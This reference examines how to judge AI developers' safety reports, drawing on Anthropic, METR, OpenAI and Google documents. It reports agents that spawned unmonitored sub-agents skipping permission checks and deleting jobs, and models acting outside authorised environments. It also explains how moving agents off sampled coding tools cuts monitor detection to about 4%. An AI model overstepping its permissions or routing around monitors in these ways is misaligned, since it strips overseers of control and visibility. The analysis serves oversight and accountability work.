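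Anthropic also had to correct the system card for Mythos Preview one day after publication. According to the changelog, Anthropic removed a quotation that it had attributed to Mythos Preview but that came from Opus 4.6. The error probably misled nobody about the risk, but the substitution test wouldn't have caught it, because the quotation could have come from either model.

The EU Code requires an updated Model Report to include a version number, a date and an account of how and why it changed. The reasons are the useful part, because a text comparison can show which words changed but not whether the developer learned something new, fixed a mistake or softened a claim it could no longer defend.

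### The contractor platforms

In February, Anthropic described in some detail its filters against biological weapons and the exemptions it granted after manual vetting. Apart from a product for US officials with security clearances, the exemptions covered up to 10,000 people at a life sciences company and a few hundred others. In November 2025, Anthropic had tightened the process by granting exemptions to individual employees rather than whole organisations. It also sent identical test prompts through Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own platform to check that the filters blocked the same content "across all surfaces".

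Anthropic's platforms for contractors were not on that list. According to The Next Web's account of details Anthropic published in August, a software flag meant only for internal use had switched off the filters for all traffic on these platforms. The filters were off from May 2025, when the filtered models were first deployed, until April 2026. The 50,000 or so people with access made around 133 million exchanges. Vendors had vetted the contractors they employed, but many of these vendors couldn't have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic worries about.

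The contractors therefore outnumbered the exempt users outside government by almost five to one. Anthropic had tightened its rules for the smaller group, while the larger group went unfiltered and was absent from the report.

The February report contains a standard for judging such a failure. Anthropic expected that a highly effective, publicly known trick for getting past its filters would be available on at most one day in five to ten. It also expected periods when the filters were down to be rare, and said it would treat them as somewhat similar to having such a trick available, but worse. The filters were down for the contractors every day for eleven months.

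rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that the flag also stopped the system from logging conversations that the filters would have flagged, so nothing from these platforms reached human reviewers. This made the gap difficult to find, because somebody looking at the logs would have seen no alarms whether or not all the contractors were harmless.

Anthropic went back through the transcripts to look for misuse. According to The Next Web, it had its model Claude Sonnet 5 read every message a person had sent during the period, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises, in which contractors try to get dangerous answers. Staff read all 62 remaining transcripts and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming ones. They found a handful of conversations that could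 have had either a harmless or a harmful purpose, but no clearly concerning misuse.

This is decent evidence that misuse wasn't widespread. It is weaker evidence about a careful attacker. Anthropic conceded in a footnote that somebody with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have served the purpose. Dangerous questions are normal in that job, and staff didn't read most of the red-teaming transcripts. If one of the 378 had come from a real attacker, a random sample of 30 would have had about an 8% chance of including it. If ten had, the chance of including at least one would have been about 57%, and a reader would still have had to tell it apart from ordinary red-teaming.

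Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. In February, it had assumed that a non-expert would need dozens of queries over weeks or months to build a weapon. But a person can spread those queries over many short conversations. Contractors averaged about 2,660 exchanges each. Use may have varied widely between people, and most exchanges were presumably about ordinary subjects, but the average shows that many contractors had plenty of repeated access. A count of how many biology conversations each person held, and over what period, would be more reassuring than the length of a typical one.

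Anthropic's correction of the February rating for known weapons from "very low" to "low" makes sense even though the review found no clear misuse. The rating describes how likely a catastrophe was, and the risk was higher than Anthropic had thought whether or not anyone took advantage. The February rating also depended on the filters rather than on the models being harmless. Without filters, the risk depends mainly on how much an unprotected model can help, and the trial in the February table had measured that only for Opus 4.

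The Next Web also describes a smaller incident. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, again without the biological filters. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

### When the developer learns something new

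In the contractor case, the filters had been off on those platforms from the beginning, but Anthropic only found out in 2026. A rule that requires an update only for a new model or tool would have missed the problem, because the deployment hadn't changed. A rule that requires an update when the original reasons no longer hold would cover it. Kelly and McDermid's method would too, since new information can challenge a safety case as much as a redesign can.

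Automatic indicators would have helped only if somebody had designed them carefully. A count of the filters' alarms would have stayed at zero. Comparing the number of exchanges on each platform with the number the filters had inspected would have exposed the gap quickly, but only if the comparison included the contractor platforms.

Anthropic closed the gap in April and told the public on 14 August, in its next scheduled report. Until then, readers of the February report were relying on a rating that had lost its main support. A short notice in April, saying that one group of users had been unfiltered and that a review was under way, would have let readers discount the rating sooner. Anthropic deserves credit for reopening a rating that had already served its purpose, and for warning that other such gaps were now more likely to exist.

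The August report also contains a less dramatic example of how a claim can weaken when the same model works through a different route. According to rud.is, one of Anthropic's monitors samples 25% of the most consequential actions that AI agents take through common coding tools, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models use tools. Part of Anthropic's argument is that a model trying to cause harm would probably try more than once, so staff would detect at least one attempt. Suppose that a model takes 20 harmful actions, that the monitor samples each one independently, and that it recognises everything it samples. The chance of detecting at least one is:

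$$1 - 0.75^{20} \approx 99.7\% \qquad \text{or} \qquad 1 - 0.998^{20} \approx 3.9\%$$

The higher figure is for the coding tools and the lower one is for the other traffic. If a team moved its agents off the coding tools, the sentence "we monitor how our models act internally" would still be true, but almost all of the protection would be gone. According to rud.is, the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher misalignment rating all happened where the monitor samples 0.2%.

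Old settings can also cause trouble. In another incident from the August report, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computer cluster, and instructions left over from earlier work led it to start more agents that skipped permission checks. None of this was monitored. One of the agents deleted a large number of jobs, which is how Anthropic learned about the agents. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

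### A change table for Kestrel

A developer can apply this by making a table of changes before it updates a deployment. Suppose Kestrel's safety case contains two claims. The first is that Kestrel 3.2 can't raise a data analyst to the level of an apprentice hacker. The evidence for this is the model's score of 11 out of 40 after testers removed the step limit. The second is that a filter blocks at least 95% of requests for help making poisons.

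The developer now plans to give Kestrel a scanner that searches networks for weaknesses, open an unfiltered service to 400 toxicologists at a drug company, and replace version 3.2 with version 3.3, which has had more training in programming.

| Change | Claims affected | Evidence still valid | Tests to rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network scanner | Hacking claim, since the testers never gave Kestrel a scanner | The filter results, and the human scores if the apprentices could use scanners | All 40 exercises, with the scanner |
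| 400 toxicologists without the filter | Poison claim, which fails for this group and needs a new argument based on vetting and account security | The hacking score, and the filter results for everyone else | How much the unfiltered model helps with poisons, whether the filter is off for these 400 accounts only, and whether logging still works |
| Version 3.3 | Both claims | The description of the attacker, the pass mark, and the exercises if version 3.3 didn't see them in training | The exercises, with a new effort to draw out the model's abilities, and the filter test on the new model's answers |

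The table justifies reusing some results and shows which ones the developer can't simply copy into the next report. The developer needn't test apprentices again, or repeat the hacking exercises just because some toxicologists have joined. Without such a table, a developer might write that it "reviewed the planned changes and confirmed that our conclusions continue to hold", which it could say whether it had spent a month testing or five minutes in a meeting.

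A table with one row for each change can still miss what the changes do together. Suppose the scanner raises Kestrel 3.2's score from 11 to 13, and version 3.3 also scores 13 without the scanner. Both scores are below the threshold of 14, so a developer that tests the changes separately will approve them. But if the two gains add up, version 3.3 with the scanner, which is the combination customers will use, will score 15.

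## Can readers without inside access tell?

If Kestrel's developer published its change table, an outsider could see which tests the developer needed to rerun. Only someone with access to the company could check that staff had rerun them, or that the filter was off for just 400 accounts. People disagree about how much this matters. Some think a careful reader can judge a report from its text, because generic claims and weak inferences are visible there. Others think only a reviewer with access can judge it, because a specific and well-argued report may still be wrong or leave out the worst part.

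After reading Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, thezvi was moderately reassured, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Readers can't test that presumption by reading the report more closely. For example, nobody could have found the contractor-platform gap by reading the February report, because it never mentioned those platforms.

METR's May 2026 review of the section on automated research allows a rough comparison of the two views. In the original version, METR raised nine issues, five of them significant. Six of the nine, including four of the significant ones, concerned reasoning that an outsider could have questioned using only the risk report and the system card. One of these six, the problem with the 50% mark, was easier to see with the survey form. The other three issues depended on documents Anthropic had shared privately, and the significant one was the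 missing sixteenth answer. So an outsider could have discovered that the argument was weak, but not that one of its facts was wrong. This comparison covers one review of five pages and only the problems METR found.

### Reasons for withholding detail

A developer that publishes everything can do harm. Attackers can use a working method of getting past a filter until somebody fixes the filter, thieves can use a description of how a company guards its model weights, and competitors can use details of training methods. Anthropic gives legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy as reasons for redacting its risk reports. Publishing everything would also lead employees to write less down, because they would expect the public to read every word.

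Trade secrecy deserves more suspicion than the other reasons for withholding information, because it mainly benefits the company. But a safety argument sometimes depends on a trade secret. For example, a company may argue that a new model is safe partly because it isn't much more powerful than the last one. The best evidence for that may be how much more computing power went into training it, which competitors would want to know.

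A developer can redact a passage without making it generic. Suppose Kestrel's developer has found an attack that still works on other companies' models. It could write:

> We tested the filter with [method withheld because it still works elsewhere]. The filter let through 12 of 300 requests. An outside reviewer has read the full passage.

From a marked omission, readers learn that something is missing, roughly what it is, why it is missing and who has seen it. They also get the result, which they need most. They would learn none of this if bland text replaced the missing material without notice.

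An outsider with access can then check the redactions by comparing the two versions. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR did this at Anthropic's request, using four criteria:

- **Scope** is the general nature and extent of what the developer removed.
- **Justification** is whether the reviewer accepts the reasons the developer gave publicly.
- **Balance** is whether the redactions weigh the company's legitimate interests fairly against the public's interest in knowing.
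- **Materiality** is whether the missing text matters to any of the reviewer's substantive disagreements with the report.

METR found that the redactions were small, that Anthropic had marked each one in place, and that they struck a reasonable balance. The only ones that mattered to its assessment concerned how Opus 4 differed from the models before and after it. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise this material, and the final report states that METR had seen an estimate of the increase in computing power, but doesn't give the figure.

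A developer can mark only the text it removes from a report, so readers get no sign of evidence that was never included. Anthropic's February 2026 report summarised the results of a staff survey but left out the survey form, with no mark to show the omission. METR noted that the section relied substantially on unpublished evidence of this kind, and didn't review whether leaving it out was appropriate.

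A developer could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the full report, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. A court or regulator that later obtained the report could then confirm that it was the version the reviewer had read, although the fingerprint wouldn't show that the report was true.

### What access added in 2025

Between August and October 2025, METR saw the unredacted pilot report, a draft review by Anthropic's stress-testing team, sample data from the company's alignment tests, and internal evidence about how autonomous Opus 4 was. It also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm or deny. One was that Anthropic had told METR about anything surprising the model could do that would substantially affect its dangerous capabilities.

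The checklist also included a question about the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Staff read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If training rewards or penalises the reasoning, the model may learn to produce reasoning that looks good, and staff learn less from reading it. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

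This is good evidence for the value of access. The original answer was specific and concerned a fact that affected how far anyone could trust the monitoring, yet no reader could have caught the mistake from the text. METR attributed it to internal miscommunication, so even an honest company would have published it.

Access also improved the report before publication. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published review lists 9 and 3. Anthropic had fixed many of the earlier issues, though some of the later ones were new.

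METR still had to take a lot on trust. It couldn't directly verify the estimates of computing power. It also couldn't publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist, so readers can't examine them. METR wanted to test those answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but it had completed only one interview by publication. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies in that interview. If one employee in ten knew that an answer was wrong and would admit it, one interview would have a 10% chance of reaching such a person, while 20 interviews would have a chance of about 88% ($1 - 0.9^{20}$).

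When METR announced the review, it warned that it had assumed good faith on many claims and that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the process. This kind of access review is therefore much better at catching honest mistakes than deception.

### Who can stop a review

Readers can rely less on a reviewer's verdict if the developer can suppress it. METR's working terms have varied. The table compares two of its reviews of Anthropic's reports with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a joint assessment of AI agents that companies use internally.

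| Review | Private evidence | Company's control over publication | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal data, written answers and an interview | A check for leaks, under a nondisclosure agreement | Anthropic changed nothing |
| Automated research, May 2026 | Survey questions, an internal review and summaries of staff follow-ups | A nondisclosure agreement, a right to redact and a general veto | Anthropic redacted nothing and didn't use the veto |
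| *Frontier Risk Report*, 2026 | Internal models at four companies, and information about how staff use and monitor them | Each company could leave silently or redact its own information, but couldn't block the final report | METR removed some supporting details |

How damaging the veto in May is depends on what readers know. Suppose a reviewer endorses 90% of reports on safe systems and 30% of reports on unsafe ones. An endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of safety. No developer would veto an endorsement, so the ratio is still 3 when the developer has a veto.

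The veto mostly affects how a reader should interpret the absence of a published review. If the developer suppresses half of the unfavourable reviews, no review appears for 5% of safe systems and 35% of unsafe ones. A reader who knew that a review was under way, and who started with a 10% chance that the system was unsafe, should raise that to about 44% if no review appears. A reader who had never heard of the review would not notice that it was missing. It therefore matters that Anthropic, under the May terms, also let METR say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the report.

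A veto can also do damage even if nobody uses it. If the threat of a veto led the reviewer to change half of its unfavourable verdicts to endorsements, the ratio for an endorsement would fall from 3 to about 1.5. METR's May review shows little sign of this, as it found that Anthropic's evidence didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR says the veto existed because the process was still a pilot, and it wants future agreements to cover only redactions.

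The May review was also late, coming out about nine weeks after METR began on 6 March. On 7 April, before it was published, Anthropic released its risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. The review was still useful to anyone relying on Opus 4.6, but METR said its conclusions didn't apply to Mythos Preview, Anthropic's newest model.

The current version of Anthropic's safety framework promises better terms for what it calls a full external review. Reviewers would have no financial interest in Anthropic, get the report within a week of the board receiving it, and publish their comments about 30 days later. They could criticise the company as long as they kept confidential information secret. But such a review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and has redactions so important that a public reader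 couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions.

Anthropic's executives, its board or its oversight trust decide whether the redactions are that important. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report and can object, which is a useful check, though it relies on people who work for the company. The trust can also request a review at any time, but according to thezvi, it didn't for the August report.

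### Evidence from four companies

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought. They also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved the unpublished facts that METR could disclose. METR based the public report on those facts, its own tests and published sources.

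The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it, which made this assessment more independent than the May review. METR also assessed each company over a fixed period instead of waiting for a product launch, so a company couldn't avoid scrutiny by keeping its strongest model in-house.

METR acknowledged the weaknesses. Any company could have left silently, so the list of participants may not include every company that started. METR disclosed a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details were removed without notice. It needed a fairly strong reason to challenge a redaction. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It explained that it depends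 on good working relationships with them.

A reader commenting under the summary thought that METR needs these relationships more than the companies need METR. That is probably true as long as reviews are voluntary, and it affects how specific the public text can be. Anonymity can make a specific finding generic for a reader who has to act on it. Suppose METR wrote that one of the four companies didn't monitor a certain kind of internal use. This would be informative about the industry, but someone deciding whether to rely on a particular company would learn only that there was a one in four chance the finding was about that company.

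### An unanswered question about Google

Expert readers can fail to establish even a basic fact from a safety report. Google's report on Gemini 4 seemed to mention in passing that the company trains on the chain of thought (CoT). This surprised researchers at Redwood Research, who couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind (GDM) does so on purpose and published a post titled "We don't understand whether GDM intentionally trains on CoT".

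METR's questions on this same subject had led Anthropic to correct itself, but METR could ask and expect an answer. Redwood Research specialises in the risks of deceptive AI and has advised Google DeepMind, so an ordinary reader is unlikely to do better. Google could easily have avoided the fault by stating whether it rewards or penalises the chain of thought, at which stages of training, and whether this was intentional. None of this information would help anyone misuse the model, although Google might regard some of it as a trade secret.

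Outside reviewers studied one of Google DeepMind's safety cases, along with its safety framework and the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide whether to deploy a model or had written it only as research.

In both cases, the careful readers at least noticed the ambiguity and could say exactly what was missing. The company could easily answer a public question like Redwood Research's, and a refusal would be informative. Redwood Research has had more success with OpenAI. For *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, its staff discussed OpenAI's evidence on accidental training of this kind with people at the company, and the reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

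Companies don't always answer outsiders' questions, even when the person asking has some authority. In August 2026, Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic about the incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems. In a second letter, he complained that Anthropic hadn't released the logs or fully answered most of his questions (Casar, 2026). One unanswered question was how often in the past year its internal models had acted outside the environments they were authorised to use. Anthropic is planning an independent review of the incidents with METR, which may uncover more than a letter can.

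### Asking Claude to check

A language model can read far more internal material than a human reviewer, and it's cheaper. For its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything the company knew. According to The Next Web, the review took 24 minutes.

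Claude opened its review by disclosing a conflict of interest, since a Claude model was reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It judged the section candid and largely faithful but made three criticisms. The first was that one part was more reassuring than the full record supported. The second was that a mechanism the report relied on to keep certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some test material had leaked into the training data. The third was about the incident Anthropic had redacted completely, which Claude thought the company could have published in a more abstract form. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, it would have been worthwhile to address the first two in more detail.

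The review's criticisms are stronger evidence than its praise. A model biased towards its developer or its own family of models might call the section faithful whether it was or not, but it would have less reason to report that a safeguard had failed repeatedly. Outside readers can't check that claim against Anthropic's records, as its staff can, and they also have to trust that Anthropic gave the model the right files. The conflict of interest goes beyond the one Claude disclosed, because Anthropic trained the reviewer, wrote its instructions and decided whether to publish the result.

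It would help to know whether a second reviewer, human or AI, would have picked out the same three faults, but nobody seems to have measured how often reviewers of AI risk reports agree. The 2025 pilot report had two reviews, but METR saw a draft of the internal team's review while writing its own, so agreement between them would be weaker evidence than agreement between reviewers who worked separately.

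Anyone who does run such a study should correct for luck. Suppose two reviewers each approve 90% of reports. Even if they decided at random, they would agree on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2$, or 82%, of them. If they actually agreed on 85%, the usual measure of agreement beyond chance, Cohen's kappa, would be:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.17$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Reporting only the 85% agreement would hide how rarely the two reviewers objected to the same reports.

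### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which goes further than the laws in California and New York. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the governor signed the bill, Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini, audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

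The law gives auditors some of what METR has had to negotiate. According to DLA Piper (2026), an auditor must be independent, have appropriate experience and be given access to all necessary materials, and must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. Unlike the companies in METR's pilot, a developer couldn't leave the process at will.

Accounts of the law differ on how much of the audit the public will see. MS Law Group describes a public summary, with redacted versions for regulators. Carahsoft, a technology supplier, says the developer must publish both the summary and a redacted report within 30 days. Publishing the redacted report too would be far more useful to outsiders, because a summary could easily include only the conclusion that the auditor found no material problems.

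Legislators also argued about who should be allowed to audit. WTTW's *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reports that John Curran, the Republican leader in the state Senate, complained in May that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Amendments tightened the rules, but TechNet, an industry group, was still concerned about the role the law gives private auditors. Auditors who have qualifications and access may still make little effort. The Nimrod's independent adviser had both, and it signed off the safety case without reading any of the reports.

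The bigger limitation is the scope of the audit, which MS Law Group lists as whether the company complies with its own safety framework, whether its internal controls work, and whether there are material gaps. An auditor could have caught the contractor-platform gap if Anthropic had committed in its framework to filters on every access route, because somebody would have had to test each one. But if a company commits only to "appropriate safeguards", almost any safeguard complies, and an auditor with full access can do little more than confirm that the company has some. Developers write their own frameworks, so a developer could make its audit easier by committing to less.

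## Do the tests agree on the same documents?

A reader, or an auditor with more access than the law requires, can ask several different questions about the same sentence, and the sentence can do well on one and badly on another. Descriptions of safeguards against biological misuse show this clearly, and one of them is now known to have had a serious omission. Five questions cover most of what the different views of informativeness recommend:

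1. Substitution: would the passage still stand if it described another model?
2. Falsification: could a reader name a finding that would make the claim false?
3. Evidence: would the evidence have looked different if the safeguard had failed?
4. Routes: does the developer list the access routes that the claim covers?
5. Change: did the developer change the passage where the deployment changed?

An informative passage gets a "no" on substitution and a "yes" on everything else.

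### Five passages from two companies

The longest of the five comes from Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which covers the safeguards for the company's stronger models, and the ways around them, in about eight pages. Besides the filters and the vetted exemptions, it describes a bounty programme in which more than 100 active hackers a month tried to get a special free version of the model to answer eight harmful biology questions. Hired investigators searched the dark web for stolen access keys and for jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic also considered eight ways an attacker might get sustained help, such as buying a jailbreak or stealing the model's weights, and redacted one of them. The closest thing to an earlier edition is Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report.

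Anthropic makes a much shorter statement in the summary of its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September. It writes that it deployed the model with "the same expanded biological safeguards" it had applied to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Three weeks earlier, in the card for Fable 5.1, it had written nearly the same sentence about Fable 5.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. In the announcement, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic says Fable has "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards to guard against misuse" and can therefore be made available to everyone.

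OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. In its overview of the risk assessment, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI wrote that it had applied "our strongest safeguards yet" to the two new models.

The fifth passage concerns GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development that OpenAI supplies only to organisations it approves. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), dated 30 October, has separate sections on who gets access and on biological safeguards. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), the model has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model, and had no additional training. The two differ in which questions they answer and who can use them.

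The table shows how the five questions work on different kinds of text. It can't show which company is safer, or even which one reports better, because the passages weren't all meant to give the same level of detail. Three of them are single sentences from a summary, an overview or an announcement, where nobody expects a list of access routes, and the GPT-6.2 card has whole chapters on safeguards and internal deployment. The table also doesn't show how Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI write about biological safeguards.

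The answers are this reference's own reading, and a careful reader could dispute several of them.

| Passage | Stands for another model? | What would make it false? | Would the evidence differ after a failure? | Routes listed? | Changed with the deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February risk report, pp. 69–76 | Only for models behind the same filters (p. 69) | Frequent jailbreaks, or periods without filters (p. 74) | Only on the routes tested (pp. 70, 76) | Customers' routes, but not contractors' (pp. 69–70, 76) | Yes, with a list of changes (p. 71) |
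| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 card: "the same expanded biological safeguards" (p. 2) | Yes for Fable 5.1, probably not for Opus 5 | Any difference from Fable's safeguards | No evidence in the sentence | No | Probably ("expanded") |
| Fable 5.2 announcement, in NDTV Profit: "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards" | Yes | Very little, as "strong" has no measure | No evidence in the sentence | Broadly ("all users") | Hard to tell |
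| GPT-6.2 card, in thezvi: "our strongest safeguards yet" | Yes, for almost any new flagship | Very little, as "strongest" has no measure | No evidence in the sentence | No | Hard to tell ("yet" implies an unnamed change) |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 addendum, in Infobae: "mismos pesos" (same weights) as Astra | No, not even for Astra | A repeat of the refusal test with a different result | Partly | Customers' routes, including exclusions | Yes, refusals rose from 1.8% to 9.4% |

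### The doubtful answers

The sentence about Opus 5.5 looks like boilerplate, and a program comparing it with the Fable 5.1 card would probably classify it that way. It stays true if Fable 5.1 replaces Opus 5.5. Substituting Opus 5, the previous model in the same line, is more revealing. Anthropic's August post *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explained that Fable 5 passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. Opus 5 was therefore allowed to handle requests that Fable 5 wasn't, so the sentence would probably be false of Opus 5. If so, "expanded" describes a real tightening for customers who upgrade from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5.

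It's less clear what "the same" means. Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology safeguards in August, two months after the model's launch. When it wrote on 1 September that Fable 5.1 had the same biological safeguards "we deployed with Claude Fable 5", it could have meant the June version or the August one. Its paragraph on cybersecurity avoids this problem by comparing Fable 5.1's false alarms with those of Fable 5 "at launch". Adding a date to the sentence on biology would also make it clear.

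OpenAI's claim of "strongest safeguards yet" is doubtful for a different reason. It could be false, but a reader couldn't show that an older set of safeguards was better without an agreed way to measure the strength of a whole set. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI says it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". That disclosure does much better on the evidence question, because test results got worse when a safeguard got weaker, and on the change question, because OpenAI altered the models in response. thezvi notes that the adjustment fixed only part of the problem. Both statements could be true if OpenAI strengthened its filters while the models themselves became easier to trick, but someone who read only the first would assume that everything had improved. The disclosure covers high-risk requests in general, so it's also unclear how much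 of the regression involved biology.

The evidence for GPT-Rosalind-6 is a test of risky biological knowledge, on which the model refused 9.4% of questions and Astra refused 29.2%. The rate would presumably drop if the model stopped refusing, so the test can detect one kind of failure. But OpenAI deliberately relaxed the refusals and relies more on vetting. Customers must restrict the model to authorised users, and the refusal rate would not change if a customer gave its password to someone unauthorised.

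The choice of comparison matters here too. OpenAI could truthfully call Rosalind-6 stricter than its predecessor, which refused 1.8%, or more permissive than Astra. Readers need the refusal rates of all three models to make both comparisons.

### Precise figures that answer another question

The February passage contains many figures but omits an access route, so it does well on the substitution test and badly on the routes test. Other passages about biology have enough detail to pass the substitution test but fail other tests.

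thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that Anthropic asked teams of experts to use Mythos 5.2 on difficult research tasks. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought that without the model they couldn't have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 fell short of its CB-2 threshold, the level at which a model could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons.

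These figures would be false of any other model. But thezvi, who agreed with the conclusion, wanted to know how much higher the graders' estimate of 15 days would have had to be to change it. Would Anthropic have decided differently at 25 days? Without a stated limit, readers can see the number rise from one card to the next without learning when to worry. The teams also had operational problems that Anthropic attributed partly to the particular interfaces through which they used the model, so an attacker with a smoother interface might do better than the test suggests.

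Most of the precise figures in the GPT-6.2 card are about capabilities. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes the tests on pages 7 to 22. In one, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked the model to predict which hypotheses the experiments would support. In another, the model had to carry out much of a simulated laboratory workflow on three harmless organisms. No other developer could copy these pages, but OpenAI could publish them unchanged even if all its biological filters were switched off, because the tests measure the model's capabilities rather than the safeguards against misuse. Readers of these sixteen detailed pages on biology can easily assume that the safeguards were examined in equal detail.

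A single score can also mix the two together. On the same knowledge test, with refusals counted as wrong, Rosalind-6 scored 78.3% and Astra scored 63.3%. A reader might conclude that Rosalind-6 knows more about dangerous biology, but the models have the same weights. Dividing each score by the share of questions that the model answered gives a rough correction:

$$\frac{78.3}{100 - 9.4} \approx 86\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{63.3}{100 - 29.2} \approx 89\%$$

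The two models did about equally well on the questions they answered. This correction for refusals is approximate, because OpenAI scored the most frequent answer from 32 attempts, and refusals may have varied between attempts. OpenAI instead counts every refusal as correct, to estimate how much ability the safety training might be hiding. With that adjustment, Rosalind-6 gets 85.0%, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of "High" capability. Publishing the adjusted score with the refusal rate lets readers distinguish the model's ability from its tendency to refuse.

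Sometimes a figure should change even though the deployment hasn't. On the day it released Rosalind-6, OpenAI corrected a biology score in Astra's existing card from 61.6% to 59.2%, because SecureBio had let Astra search the web but not the models it was compared with. A reader who applied the change question literally would miss the value of this correction, since neither Astra nor its safeguards had changed.

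### Plain wording that does its job

The Opus 5.5 sentence does badly on two of the five questions because it gives no evidence and lists no routes, but it may still be good enough for a summary. A customer who already knows what Fable 5.1 refuses to do in biology learns what to expect from Opus 5.5, and a researcher learns which earlier documents to open. Rewording the sentence for variety would make it worse, because readers would wonder whether different words meant different safeguards.

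In the summary of the Opus 4.8 card, by contrast, Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks from deploying the model "remain low given our current mitigations". Both sentences are short and could be reused in the next card, but a reader can at least check "the same safeguards as Fable 5.1". "Current mitigations" doesn't identify anything to look up, so any developer that thought well of its own safeguards could publish the Opus 4.8 sentence, even if those safeguards had stopped working without its noticing.

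Such a reference is only as good as the document it leads to. If the Opus 5.5 card points to Fable 5.1, whose card points to Fable 5, and the description of Fable 5 omits an access route, all three omit it. Standard wording makes checking easier because there is one description to check thoroughly instead of three, but a mistake in that description is repeated in everything that relies on it.

### Asking about exclusions

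*A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026), one individual's proposal, improves the question about routes. It sets out eight categories for judging a public safety claim, including its threat model, evidence, safeguards and arrangements for revision. Under the first category, scope, the auditor looks for the model version, the interface through which people use it and any exclusions, and checks whether the document is up to date.

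Listing exclusions is the useful addition, because a developer can list the public app and the programming interface without stating whether the list is complete. If it also has to list what it left out, silence about contractors becomes harder to explain. Infobae's account of GPT-Rosalind-6 is an example. The model is available in two parts of ChatGPT, Work and Codex, and through the programming interface with separate approval. It isn't in the ordinary chat tab and, according to OpenAI's help centre, Amazon's cloud service doesn't offer it. Government bodies have their own route, limited to approved uses such as biodefence. These are all routes for customers, though, so somebody checking for gaps would still want to ask about staff and contractors.

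Samadi also proposes a score. The auditor rates each category from 0 to 4, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 100:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_i \, \frac{r_i}{4}$$

Scope has a weight of only 10. A document that omitted a whole access route and got 2 out of 4 for scope would still score 95 if it had full marks for everything else, and even a zero for scope would leave it with 90. An omitted route can also undermine the claims about safeguards, but an auditor who doesn't know about the route won't deduct marks for that. A reader who wants to catch omissions should therefore look at the scope rating rather than rely on the total.

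Samadi sensibly keeps the score separate from a label for confidence in the evidence. Averaging the two would hide cases where a tidy document relies on tests that nobody outside the company has seen.

### What would have exposed the February omission?

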